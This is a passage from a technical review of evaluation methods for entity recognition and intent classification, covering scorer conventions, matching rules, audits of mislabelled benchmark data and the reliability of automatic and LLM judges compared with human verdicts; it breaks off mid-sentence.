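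Lignos and Kamyab (2020), in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, discovered the difference between scorers when their copies of a popular toolkit's models scored lower than the originals. The toolkit's own scorer apparently discarded malformed sequences. On the English CoNLL-2003 test set, it gave scores about 0.5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than a CoNLL-style scorer. The gap almost disappeared for models with an output layer that considers neighbouring labels, because these models rarely produce malformed sequences.

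Using one scorer before and after retraining does not fully remove the problem. Lignos and Kamyab found gaps of several points early in training, when models probably produce more malformed sequences. A scorer that discards these inflates the weak model's score more than the strong one's, so it can make the gain from training look smaller.

In *SeqScore*, Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos (2021) repeated the comparison on ten African languages with two multilingual models. Discarding malformed sequences gave the higher score every time, by 0.61 points on average and 1.27 at most, though only four of the 19 differences were statistically significant. They also found malformed sequences in the reference labels of two well-known datasets, where a scorer that discards them removes entities from the answer key.

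There is still no settled way to treat malformed fragments. *Diffusion-MF* (Floquet, Le Roux and Tomeh, 2026) ignores them and keeps the complete entities. With a pretrained encoder, three versions of its system score between 92.43 and 92.51 on CoNLL-2003. These scores can be compared with each other because they come from the same scorer. But a change of scorer can shift a result by half a point, much more than the difference between the three versions, so a reader cannot safely compare such scores across papers. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a thesis on Arabic and English entity recognition, lists undocumented scorer behaviour among the reasons published results are hard to reproduce.

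GLiNER2 predicts whole spans, so it avoids malformed label sequences, but generative models can produce malformed output when they return entities in a structured format such as JSON. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes rules for recovering complete entities from a list that breaks off in the middle. If the program can't recover a list, it treats the response as having no entities. This adds false negatives but no false positives, so an unreadable response can score better than a readable one with many near misses.

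The method of averaging can change the result far more. Pooled (micro-averaged) F1 adds up the counts for all entity types before applying the formula. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each type. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.95 on the 900 places in a log and 0.50 on the 100 laws. If precision equals recall for both types, pooled F1 is 0.905 and macro-averaged F1 is 0.725.

Real models show gaps of this kind. In *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) tested three widely used software libraries on OntoNotes, an English dataset with 18 types. Pooled F1 was about 89 for all three, but scores for the four rarest types (languages, laws, events and products) ranged from 53 to 74. The macro average gives rare types more weight, but it becomes unstable when a type has only a handful of examples. The Japanese clinical study includes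 only the 48 categories with at least 20 different reference entities in its test data.

When a sentence has no entities and the model correctly returns none, F1 is 0/0, which is undefined. Pooled F1 avoids the problem because such a sentence adds nothing to the counts, but a scorer that averages F1 over sentences needs a rule for these sentences. Suppose a model averages 0.80 on six sentences with entities and correctly returns nothing for four without. Counting the empty sentences as 1 gives an average of 0.88, leaving them out gives 0.80, and counting them as 0 gives 0.48.

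F1 is clearer when it is reported separately for texts that should and should not give an empty answer, as *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) does. The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall. This doesn't change F1, because the harmonic mean of two numbers is the same in either order. In a retraining loop, however, the swap could lead an agent to mistake low precision for low recall, and it would then add the wrong kind of training data.

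The pass mark for each sentence matters too, because the same single error has very different effects in short and long sentences:

| Entities in the sentence | F1 with one near miss | F1 with one missed entity | F1 with one invented entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a pass mark of 0.85, a sentence with two entities fails if the model misses one, but a sentence with five passes. F1 penalizes a wrong boundary more than a missed name, and a pass mark of 0.6 carries that bias into the data. At 0.6, a sentence with two names passes if the model misses one, and the record may go into the regression set. If the retrained model then finds the missed name but gets its boundary wrong, F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.50 and the judge records a regression.

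A pass mark of 1 avoids this, because any error fails the sentence, but it also makes sentences with many entities fail more often. If a model labels each entity correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently and with no spurious entities, it passes 90 per cent of sentences with one entity and 59 per cent of those with five. The failure set will therefore overrepresent sentences with many entities, and so will the retraining data if the team copies the set's proportions.

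### Strict, exact, partial and type matching

The penalty for near misses depends on the rule for what counts as a match. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, use a scheme from a 2013 research competition that reports four rules side by side. Strict matching requires the right span and the right type. Exact matching requires the right span but ignores the type. Partial matching accepts an overlapping span and also ignores the type, while type matching accepts an overlapping span but requires the right type. "Exact" here refers only to the span, so it is looser than the exact-match score for intents. If the reference is "Bank of England", an organisation, the rules work as follows:

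| Prediction | Strict | Exact | Partial | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank of England", organisation | match | match | match | match |
| "Bank of England", location | no | match | match | no |
| "the Bank of England", organisation | no | no | match | match |
| "England", location | no | no | match | no |

Strict matching rejects the prediction in the third row because of an extra "the", which hardly matters to anyone. Partial matching accepts that prediction, but it also accepts a country where the correct entity is its central bank. Esuli and Sebastiani show in *Evaluating Information Extraction* (2010) that if any overlap counts, a model can get a perfect score by marking the entire text as one entity.

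Esuli and Sebastiani propose counting words and the gaps between them instead of whole entities. In "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", suppose the reference entities are "quick brown" and "lazy dog", and the model returns "quick brown fox", "lazy" and "dog". The model gets five units right (four words and the gap between "quick" and "brown"), adds two wrong ones ("fox" and the gap before it), and misses the gap between "lazy" and "dog". F1 is 10/13 = 0.77, compared with 0 under strict matching and 1 if any overlap counts. A boundary error now scores better than returning no entity. A type error still doesn't, since calling San Diego a person produces three false positives and three false negatives. When Esuli and Sebastiani rescored old competition entries this way, the ranking of the systems changed substantially.

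Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use different matching rules, mostly because their texts differ. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025) gives credit for overlapping words because exact boundaries are hard to identify in informal posts about substance use. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) compares characters, so that a different space or comma does not make a whole entity count as wrong. It pairs each reference entity with at most one prediction, so that a model cannot get credit for several overlapping guesses. The privacy-policy paper accepts small differences such as a missing "the", but only if the longest shared stretch of text exceeds 90 per cent.

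By contrast, *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* (2025) added relaxed scores at reviewers' request but advises readers to rely more on the strict ones, because a partial match may lack the main word of the name. Daumé raised the same objection, which is strong in medicine because half a name can refer to a different substance.

Other papers report several scores. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) gives all four, and *CardioLM* (2026), on small language models for cardiology, combines strict and relaxed matching with both kinds of averaging. The Japanese clinical study also reports strict and relaxed scores but compares only the text of each entity, not its position. Its main scores count repeated mentions of a name once, so a model can get full credit for finding only one mention. That works for listing a patient's medicines but not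 for blacking out every mention of a name.

The choice of matching rule can affect the score more than any improvement from retraining. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) scored the same outputs under three rules. On one group of tasks, average F1 was 20.7 with strict matching, 42.7 with medium and 71.3 with lenient. The models had often found the right information but worded it or divided it between fields differently from the reference answers. On tasks whose answers had a more standard form, the rule made little difference. The effect was smaller but still large in *FRaN-X* (2025), a system for analysing how texts portray people and groups, where 15 to 25 per cent of matches appeared only under a looser rule.

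For retraining, the most useful approach is to run a strict and a lenient scorer on the same log. A prediction that fails both is probably a real error. One that fails only the strict scorer may differ from the annotation only in where the entity starts or ends, and someone should decide whether that difference matters before the case is used for training. If it doesn't matter, training on it uses up examples to teach the model the annotators' habits.

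### What neither score records

Neither score measures how much an error harms the user. Two banking assistants might each misclassify 50 of 1,000 requests. When customers ask for their balance, one shows their recent transactions and the other starts a transfer. Both have an accuracy of 95 per cent, so a loop that selects by accuracy would rank them equally, although the first one's errors are harmless. A team can weight each type of error by its estimated harm and add up the results, but the estimates have to come from people who know the business.

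Requests outside the label set are a second gap. If a classifier has to choose one of 30 intents, it gives a wrong answer to every request that fits none of them, but these errors don't lower exact match if the log contains no such requests. Even a model that can answer "out of scope" may do so too rarely. If a tenth of live traffic were out of scope, the overall accuracy of the BERT classifier that Larson and colleagues tested would drop from 96.9 to about 91 per cent. Entity F1 has the same limitation. If product names are not among the entity types, ignoring them doesn't lower a model's score, however often customers mention products.

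Both scores also depend on how closely the test data resemble the training data. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam changed only the place names in their test sentences, replacing them with generated Irish ones. F1 for places fell from about 95 to between 68 and 73, while overall F1 fell only from about 89 to between 81 and 82. When they instead replaced the personal names with Thai women's names, F1 for people fell by ten points or more, but overall F1 fell by only two to three. The models had probably memorised many names, since about three quarters of the words in the original place names also appeared in the training data.

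Names whose type differs between training and test are harder still. Tu and Lignos (2021), in *TMR*, give the example of Newcastle, which might appear in training only as a city and in the test as a football club. On Spanish news text, a BERT model found 88.9 per cent of all entities but 51.3 per cent of those it had seen in training only as another type. These made up 1.8 per cent of the test entities, so missing all of them would barely change the overall score.

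The effect of unfamiliar text varies by dataset. When Srinivasan and Vajjala replaced names in several datasets, F1 on English CoNLL-2003 fell from about 0.92 to about 0.85. On a dataset of social media posts, F1 rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, perhaps because the replacement names were more ordinary than the originals. Adding some of the altered sentences to the training data improved the models on both the original and the altered tests.

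In a retraining loop, the failure set contains the same names before and after training, so a model counts as repaired whether it has memorised the corrected names or learned to recognise such names from context. Replacing the names in the set with new ones of the same types and rerunning the test would distinguish the two cases, and the old type labels would still apply.

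## Audits of the reference labels

A wrong reference label can cause a prediction to be scored wrongly, so several research groups have rechecked the labels of well-known datasets. In *CLEANCONLL*, one of the most thorough rechecks, Rücker and Akbik (2023) examined CoNLL-2003, the source of Atreja and colleagues' entity log. They changed 7.0 per cent of the labels in the English data and 9.4 per cent in its test part. They also found that nearly half of a strong model's apparent errors were correct predictions.

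### How CleanCoNLL found wrong labels

Rücker and Akbik started from a version of the data that Reiss and colleagues had partly corrected in 2020. They looked for the remaining errors using entity links and cross-checking.

An entity link connects a name in a text to the Wikipedia page about the thing it refers to. For another project, experts had already linked 79 per cent of the entities. In a sentence about the "UK bookmakers William Hill", the original label for William Hill is "person", but the link leads to the betting company, so the type should be "organisation". A program assigned types to 4,163 of the 5,595 linked pages using the pages' categories, and two people assigned types to the other 1,432.

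Cross-checking means training a model on one part of the data and comparing its predictions with the labels in the rest. A model that has seen a name in training might repeat its label even if the label is wrong. Rücker and Akbik therefore divided the names into 20 batches and, for each batch, trained a model only on sentences that contained none of that batch's names. The model then labelled the remaining sentences, and people examined every disagreement. In the first round, 1,020 disagreements led to 521 corrections. In a later round, where the model only chose types for names already marked, 709 disagreements led to 98. Disagreements were therefore useful for finding labels to review, but too many of the original labels were kept after review to justify changing them automatically.

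Rücker and Akbik tested how the wrong labels affected scoring by training FLERT, an entity recogniser with an F1 of about 0.94 on the original data, and sampling 100 of its apparent errors. Two experts decided whether the model was wrong, the label was wrong, or both answers were defensible. In 47 cases the model was right and the label wrong. When they trained and tested FLERT on the corrected data, the number of such cases fell to 6 in 100 and F1 rose to 0.97. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (roughly 37 to 57 per cent and 2 to 13 per cent) are far apart, although the samples are small.

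### Why the share depends on the model

The 47 per cent is a share of the failures, so it depends on how good the model is. A weak model fails on many ordinary names that have correct labels. A strong model gets most of those right, so wrong labels account for a larger share of its failures.

Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), in *Named Entity Recognition*, sorted the errors of five models on the CoNLL-2003 test set by cause. Typos, badly divided text and inconsistent labels accounted for at most 67 of the weakest model's 703 errors (10 per cent) and at most 61 of the best model's 370 (16 per cent). The best model made little more than half as many errors in total, but almost as many due to faulty data. These counts leave out plain labelling mistakes, so they show the trend but not the full share of false failures.

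*Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025), a study of idioms, found a much larger contrast between smaller and larger models. The models judged whether phrases had a literal or figurative meaning, and three of the authors reviewed 15 apparent errors per model on each of two datasets. For the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, at most one of each 15 answers was valid. For those with 14 billion or more, between five and nine were.

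The 47 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to the first entity log of Atreja and colleagues, which came from an untrained model. Suppose 7 per cent of the roughly 5,380 reference entities in that log had wrong labels. Even if the model had got all of these right, and each had been scored as one false positive and one false negative, they would account for only about 750 of the log's 13,257 errors, or 6 per cent.

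Results from other tasks vary just as widely. *Joint Learning of Word and Label Embeddings for Sequence Labelling* (2019) attributes about 8 per cent of the word errors in a sample of French spoken requests to wrong reference labels, such as a hesitant "euh" marked as part of a number. In *TalkTag* (2026), a model that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech matched the reference exactly on 93.6 per cent of 687 test lines. A blind review of the other 44 found both answers acceptable in 20 cases and the model's answer better in 5. These 25 cases, more than half of the failures, were no reason to retrain, and counting them as correct would raise the score to 97.2 per cent.

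### England, the place or the football team

Earlier audits of CoNLL-2003 give different error rates. *Annotation Errors and NER* (Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala, 2024) reports that Wang and colleagues found mistakes in 5.38 per cent of the test sentences in 2019, and that Reiss and colleagues corrected 7.45 per cent of the test entities in 2020. The rates differ partly because the first counts sentences and the second counts entities, but the auditors also disagree about which labels are wrong.

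Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, compared the corrected test sets word by word. Wang and colleagues' version differed from another correction, ReCoNLL, on 276 words. Rueda and colleagues agreed with Wang's version in 69 per cent of these cases and with ReCoNLL in 27 per cent, and rejected both in the rest. When they compared their result with Reiss and colleagues' version, they adopted Reiss's label in only 5 per cent of the disagreements. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) calls many of Reiss's corrections "fundamentally incorrect". Rücker and Akbik, however, started from Reiss's version.

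Many of the disputes concern the labelling rules. In a sentence about "England manager Glenn Hoddle", the original label for England is "location". A cross-checking model predicted "organisation", and Rücker and Akbik accepted this because the sentence is about the football team. But the original guidelines use "location" when a country's name stands for its national team, and "organisation" when a city's name stands for a local club. Rueda and colleagues kept that rule. A model that answers "organisation" is therefore right under Rücker and Akbik's corrected version but wrong under Rueda and colleagues'.

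In a football headline about a surprise defeat for China, the original label for China is "person". Stanislawek and colleagues changed it to "location", while Rücker and Akbik treat China as a team and therefore an organisation, so both reject the original label. Rücker and Akbik acknowledge that their new rule for national teams doesn't strictly correct an annotation error. Some of the 47 predictions they counted as correct may therefore be wrong under the original guidelines.

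Rueda and colleagues also compared their test set with CleanCoNLL and Reiss's version. Labels differed among the three for 802 of about 50,400 words, more than the 457 labels that Rueda and colleagues had changed in the original.

The auditors agree that the original labels make good models look worse than they are. Rueda and colleagues scored three models trained on the original data against CoNLL#, and F1 rose by 2.3 to 2.7 points. Some of the repairs involved no interpretation. In 43 of the 59 sports reports that consisted of tables, a faulty sentence break cut the headline in two. When the break fell inside a name such as "National Basketball Association", no model could mark the whole name.

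The right label for a name like England depends on the product. A travel service may need every mention of the country, while a sports service needs to identify when the name refers to a team. The model's owners have to choose a rule and use it for both training and scoring. Rueda and colleagues kept the old guidelines partly because most models are still trained on the original labels. If the product can use either answer, the scorer should accept both.

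### Small corrections in OntoNotes

Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala rechecked OntoNotes, the English dataset with 18 entity types. They changed close to 10 per cent of the sentences and about 8 per cent of the entities, but most of these changes were small. In the test data, they changed only the boundaries of 820 of the 892 entities they altered, most often by removing a leading "the" or a possessive ending. The other 72, or 0.6 per cent of all test entities, received a new type.

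A strict scorer can still mark a sensible prediction wrong because of such a boundary error, while a lenient one would usually accept it. The training data also had worse faults, including a stretch of more than 5,000 lines in which the labels were misaligned with the words.

The audit found few overlooked names because its methods started from entities that annotators had already marked. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala added just three entities to the test data and left ambiguous cases unchanged. Models from three software libraries gained 1.0 to 1.6 points of F1 when trained and tested on the new labels, although their scores for amounts of money fell.

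### Overlapping intents and requests with two answers

The evidence on intent labels is weaker. The most criticised dataset is BANKING77, which contains 13,083 customer questions across 77 banking intents. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that some intents partly overlap.

Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two programs to search for label errors in the dataset's 10,003 training questions. One compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not trained on that question, and flagged 965 questions. The other looked for pairs of questions with nearly the same meaning but different labels, and flagged 590 questions. Together they flagged 14 per cent of the training questions, but only 127 questions appeared on both lists, and the programs suggested the same new label for just 80 of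 these.

Nobody confirmed the flags one by one, so the 14 per cent are only suspected errors. Some are clear mistakes, such as "how many days processing new card?" labelled as "contactless not working". Others result from the design of the label list. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" belongs to "card arrival", but a similar question about a new card belongs to "card delivery estimate". Correcting individual labels won't fix this problem. The two intents need a clearer boundary or should be merged.

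When Ying and Thomas removed the flagged questions from both the training and test data, a classifier's accuracy rose from 0.882 to 0.924. Part of the gain may come from an easier test. The original labels remain in use. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes the criticism but keeps them so that its results are comparable with earlier work.

Some questions are too vague for any single label. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) lists "what is the matter?", which BANKING77 labels "direct debit payment not recognised". The paper's method returns a set of plausible intents when a request is ambiguous, and for this question it returns more than thirty. A human adviser would ask the customer what had happened, but a model that does so fails exact match. Retraining on that failure would teach the model to guess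 an intent instead of asking.

Other requests have two clear intents. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (2022) lists as one type of label error the case where an annotator records only one of two intents. CLINC150 does not allow a second intent, since its project page, *oos eval*, describes every request as having only one. Ying and Thomas planned to check CLINC150 next, but nobody seems to have published a confirmed error rate for it. The weather question labelled as a query about a replacement card proves that errors exist, but not how common they are.

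Recent datasets also have trouble with catch-all labels. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sending customer messages to the right department, took its labels from one family of language models and had a model from another family relabel the 322 test messages without seeing those labels. The two sets of labels matched on 313 messages, or 97.2 per cent. In six of the nine disagreements, the reference label was "other" and the second model chose "technical". A payment problem caused by an outage could reasonably go to more than one department. The high agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that both models made.

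Customer traffic may be harder to label than benchmark text. *AutoNLU* (2021), which describes a system for diagnosing errors in a production assistant, calls labelling errors a "surprisingly common" cause of reported bugs. The requests that users report tend to be difficult, and outside contractors often label them, whereas language specialists oversee the training data. The list of intents can also change faster than the written guidelines. The system flags the reference label as a possible error when the identical request appears in the training data with a different label and the model is at least 90 per cent confident in its answer. A retraining loop could run this check on its failure set with almost no extra work.

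### Language models as auditors

Language models make audits cheaper, but people reject many of the suspected errors the models flag. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models relabel 160 examples from each of four factual-consistency datasets, whose labels record whether one text supports another. Two experts then reviewed every disagreement without seeing either label.

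| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong | Share of disputes upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models were more than 95 per cent confident, the experts upheld over two thirds of the disputes. Older methods based on trained classifiers do about as well as these models did on average. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had crowd workers review labels that a machine had flagged as errors in ten widely used test sets, and the workers confirmed 51 per cent. Automatically replacing every flagged label would therefore have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

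Language models are even less reliable when they label entities from scratch. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) scores several sets of machine-made labels against the reference and reports F1 of 60.7 to 70.8 on OntoNotes and 75.1 to 85.0 on a subset of CoNLL-2003. Errors in the reference may explain some of the mismatches, but human auditors changed far too few labels to explain gaps this large.

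People also disagree about labels. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish judged whether the entity labels in 500 sentences were good enough to keep. They gave the same answer for 414, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, and settled the other 86 by discussion. Errors are more common when labelling requires special training. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42 per cent of the examples checked in two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic.

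### What wrong labels do to the training data

Corrected failures make up 40 to 60 per cent of the training data in the retraining loop of Atreja and colleagues, and any wrong labels among them enter the data as corrections. If 47 per cent of the corrected failures had wrong labels, as FLERT's failures did, 19 to 28 per cent of the whole training set would be wrongly labelled. Their agent tries to filter out failures that training can't fix, which should lower the figure, but they don't report how many wrong labels the filter removes.

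The first round of retraining carries less risk, because most failures of an untrained model are real mistakes. The share of wrong corrections rises as the model improves, but the number of failures falls, so people can check a larger share of them. Reading the thousands of errors in the first entity log would take days, while reading a few hundred failures from a strong model might take an afternoon.

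Checking the failures won't reveal false passes, where the model repeats a wrong label. CleanCoNLL gives a rough idea of how many there are. Rücker and Akbik changed 9.4 per cent of the test labels, so a model that gave exactly their answers would score only about 0.91 on the original test. FLERT scored 0.94, which means that for at least 3 per cent of all entities it gave the original label where Rücker and Akbik chose a different one. Some of these are probably national teams labelled as places, which the original guidelines allow. The rest are errors that the model learned from its training data and that were then scored as correct.

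*TamilEOT* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking. Its labels are about 97.1 per cent accurate, so a model that scored much higher would have to be repeating some of their errors. A team that knows how accurate its own labels are can likewise treat a score above that figure as a warning that the model may not be better. To find the repeated errors, people have to check a sample of the outputs that matched the labels, as well as those that didn't.

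### How far to trust the auditors

Rücker and Akbik's annotators saw the existing label, the model's prediction and the type derived from Wikipedia, and knew the source of each. This helped them find inconsistencies, but it may also have biased them towards the model's answer. The annotators overlapped with the paper's authors, and the same people later judged the 100 model errors. Rücker and Akbik acknowledge that this is not ideal. The higher scores on CoNLL#, which a separate group produced, support their finding that wrong labels cause correct predictions to be counted as errors, but not the exact figure of 47 per cent.

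In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a language model proposed labels for 200 failures of AI agents, and one author reviewed each proposal before seeing the original label. The author accepted all 200. The proposals may all have been reasonable, but a reviewer who relied too heavily on the model would also have accepted them all. Having the reviewer label some cases before seeing any proposals would help distinguish these explanations.

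Blind review doesn't remove every error either. In the TamilEOT audit, one person listened to 197 clips. For three of them, the labels from seven automatic labellers all differed from the auditor's, and on listening again the auditor found that the automatic labels were correct.

Audits that examine only suspicious labels will miss errors. Northcutt and colleagues first estimated that 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, a collection of photographs, were wrong. Experts then looked at images that their program had not flagged and found that about 16 per cent of those were also mislabelled, which raised the estimate to nearly 20 per cent. Nahum and colleagues didn't recheck the labels that their models agreed with, so the true error rates in their datasets may be higher.

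A random sample avoids this problem but can require a lot of work. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) asked how many of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya an expert would have to check to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. A standard method whose guarantee holds for any data needed 4,154 checks. Their method typically needed 603, because it concentrates on groups of labels where the effect of a check on the result is most uncertain.

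The direction of labelling errors can matter more than their number. In the Kenyan records, wrong labels inflated a measure of biodiversity by 65 per cent. Mistaking cattle for a lion, for example, could add a rare species that isn't there, while confusing two common, closely related species may change the measure very little. A bank's auditors could likewise check more of the labels that trigger transfers than of those that only display a balance.

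## Automatic verdicts compared with human judgement

Checking the reference labels tests only part of an automatic judge. To test the whole judge, researchers have to compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same outputs. They seldom do this. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on measuring how certain a language model is of its answers. Sixty-one relied on automatic judges, and only 14 of those validated the judge against people. LLM judges were the most common choice (26 papers), followed by measures of word overlap (19) and exact or near-exact matching (14).

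### Exact match and token F1 in question answering

Much of the evidence comes from question answering, where a model writes a short answer in its own words. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer questions about a given text and marked 1,288 of the answers by hand. They had dropped 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong, so their results show how the automatic judges perform when the reference answers are correct.

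Exact match had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human verdicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. One model's answers never matched a reference exactly, often because it wrote, for example, "93.5%" where the reference was "93.5". Token F1, which counts shared words instead of whole entities, reached 0.40 with a pass mark of 0.5 and only 0.45 with a pass mark of 0.3. The best LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85.

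Counting false failures and false passes separately shows whether an automatic judge is too strict or too lenient, which a correlation doesn't show. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, did this for 141 answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42 per cent) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and others failed because the reference was partly wrong or the list of accepted answers was incomplete. Accepting any answer that contained a reference answer cut the false failures from 48 to 19 but also accepted two wrong answers.

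An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase of a reference answer, but it can't easily identify a correct answer that is missing from the references. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct. LLM judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given facts retrieved from outside sources scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

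### How much carries over to intents and entities

A classifier that chooses from a fixed list, such as the intent classifier of Atreja and colleagues, cannot paraphrase, so the 42 per cent figure does not apply to it. Its false failures come from wrong labels and overlapping intents.

A generative model asked for a label can wrap a right answer in extra words, which exact match then marks as wrong. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a paper on a language model, reports this problem with test questions whose answers were letters or numbers. It compares human verdicts on 1,200 answers with those of a pattern-matching program and an LLM judge, and uses the LLM judge for its evaluation. A team running its own classifier can avoid the problem more simply by restricting the model's output to the permitted labels.

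Names are also harder to paraphrase than most answers, and an entity recogniser normally copies them from the text. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists of names, dates and other short items, compares two automatic scoring methods with human verdicts on 3,313 items. An LLM judge agreed with the human verdict on 92.8 per cent of them, and a simple word-overlap rule on 89.3 per cent. The gap between the two methods is far smaller than the one Ho and colleagues found. However, neither study tested exact span boundaries, so the result supports lenient matching of names more than strict entity F1.

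How closely automatic scores match human judgement also depends on whether a team is scoring whole models or single outputs. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a question-answering dataset with many names among its answers, string-overlap metrics correlated above 0.85 with human judgement when they scored whole systems. For individual answers, even LLM judges reached only about 0.6 to 0.8. Random errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of answers, but they remain in a failure set, which is built from individual verdicts.

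An LLM judge's average scores can also stay stable across runs while its scores for individual questions change. When the ListQA team scored three models' answers five times with the same judge, each model's average varied by at most 0.0017, but 10 to 14 per cent of the questions received a different score in at least one run. In a retraining loop, measured accuracy could therefore stay stable while the failure set changed from run to run.

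### Wrong verdicts and the choice of a confidence measure

Teams that can't check every output often have people review those with the lowest confidence scores, as Pioneer's service does. This works only if low confidence indicates errors. There are many ways to measure confidence, and a team that uses automatic verdicts to choose between them may pick the wrong one.

Ilia and Aziz tested this on 300 questions. They took 100 from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered them. One person marked every answer, a second person also marked two of the twelve sets of answers, and agreement between the two was good. The automatic methods included exact match, several measures of word overlap and similarity, and two LLM judges.

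The study graded each judge by the F1 of its passes, with the human verdicts as the reference, and called judges above 0.7 good and those below 0.3 bad. Exact match was a bad judge of TriviaQA answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Under the guidelines, human judges accepted any answer that contained a reference, whereas exact match required the whole response to be identical apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces. If the reference is "Paris", a human judge would accept "It is Paris", but exact match would reject it.

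Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven confidence measures by the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A perfect measure scores 1, and an uninformative one scores 0.5. They compared the ranking based on human verdicts with the rankings based on each automatic judge. The table shows the average rank of the truly best measure for four of the twelve combinations of questions and model.

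| Questions and model | Best measure by human verdicts | Average rank with good judges | Average rank with bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | confidence the model states in words | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | agreement with the model's other sampled answers | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous), Llama 8B | probability the model gives to its answer being true | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | probability of the answer's words | 2.2 | 2.1 |

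With bad judges, the best measure's average rank was worse than fourth in nine of the twelve combinations and near the top in the other three. With good judges, its average rank was never worse than 2.3. Bad judges could also make a poor measure look excellent. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, one measure scored 0.67 and ranked last by human verdicts, but with bad judges it scored about 0.96 and usually ranked first. A strict judge that passes very few answers probably makes such results more likely, because the whole score then depends on those few answers.

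The arithmetic behind this is simple. Feng and colleagues describe a correct answer to which one confidence rule gives 1.00 and another 0.72. A common way to score such rules is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the label, where lower is better. With the true label of 1, the gaps are

(1.00 − 1)² = 0 and (0.72 − 1)² = 0.08,

so the confident rule wins. If exact match wrongly labels the answer 0, they become

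(1.00 − 0)² = 1 and (0.72 − 0)² = 0.52,

and the hesitant rule wins. Every false failure thus favours whichever rule had less confidence in a correct answer.

On 141 answers, the rules chosen with exact-match labels looked 0.239 points better than the model's stated confidence, but were 0.103 points worse when judged by human labels. If a team had accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the rest to reviewers, the chosen rules would have sent about 57 more correct answers and only 8 more wrong ones per 100 answers than the stated confidence. On a fresh set of questions, the rules were only 0.017 points worse, which could have been due to chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

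The same arithmetic applies when a classifier or an entity recogniser is scored against wrong reference labels. Nearly half of the apparent errors that Rücker and Akbik examined in a strong entity recogniser were correct predictions. High confidence scores for those predictions would have been justified, but they would have looked overconfident when checked against the original labels.

A moderate amount of human marking can prevent this. Ilia and Aziz found that 100 marked answers per combination were enough to separate good judges from bad ones. But they also found that a judge's F1 only roughly predicted how well it would rank the confidence measures, and even judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 produced quite different rankings. A team should therefore use the human verdicts to compare the confidence measures directly, not only to approve a judge.

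### LLM judges on entity labels

*Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* tests LLM judges on the entity labels in JudgeWEL, a Luxembourgish dataset. A program built the dataset by labelling Wikipedia sentences from their links, and the LLM judges then decided which sentences had labels good enough to keep. The study compared their decisions with the verdicts that two native speakers had settled on for 500 sentences.

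The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, the statistic that corrects for chance agreement:

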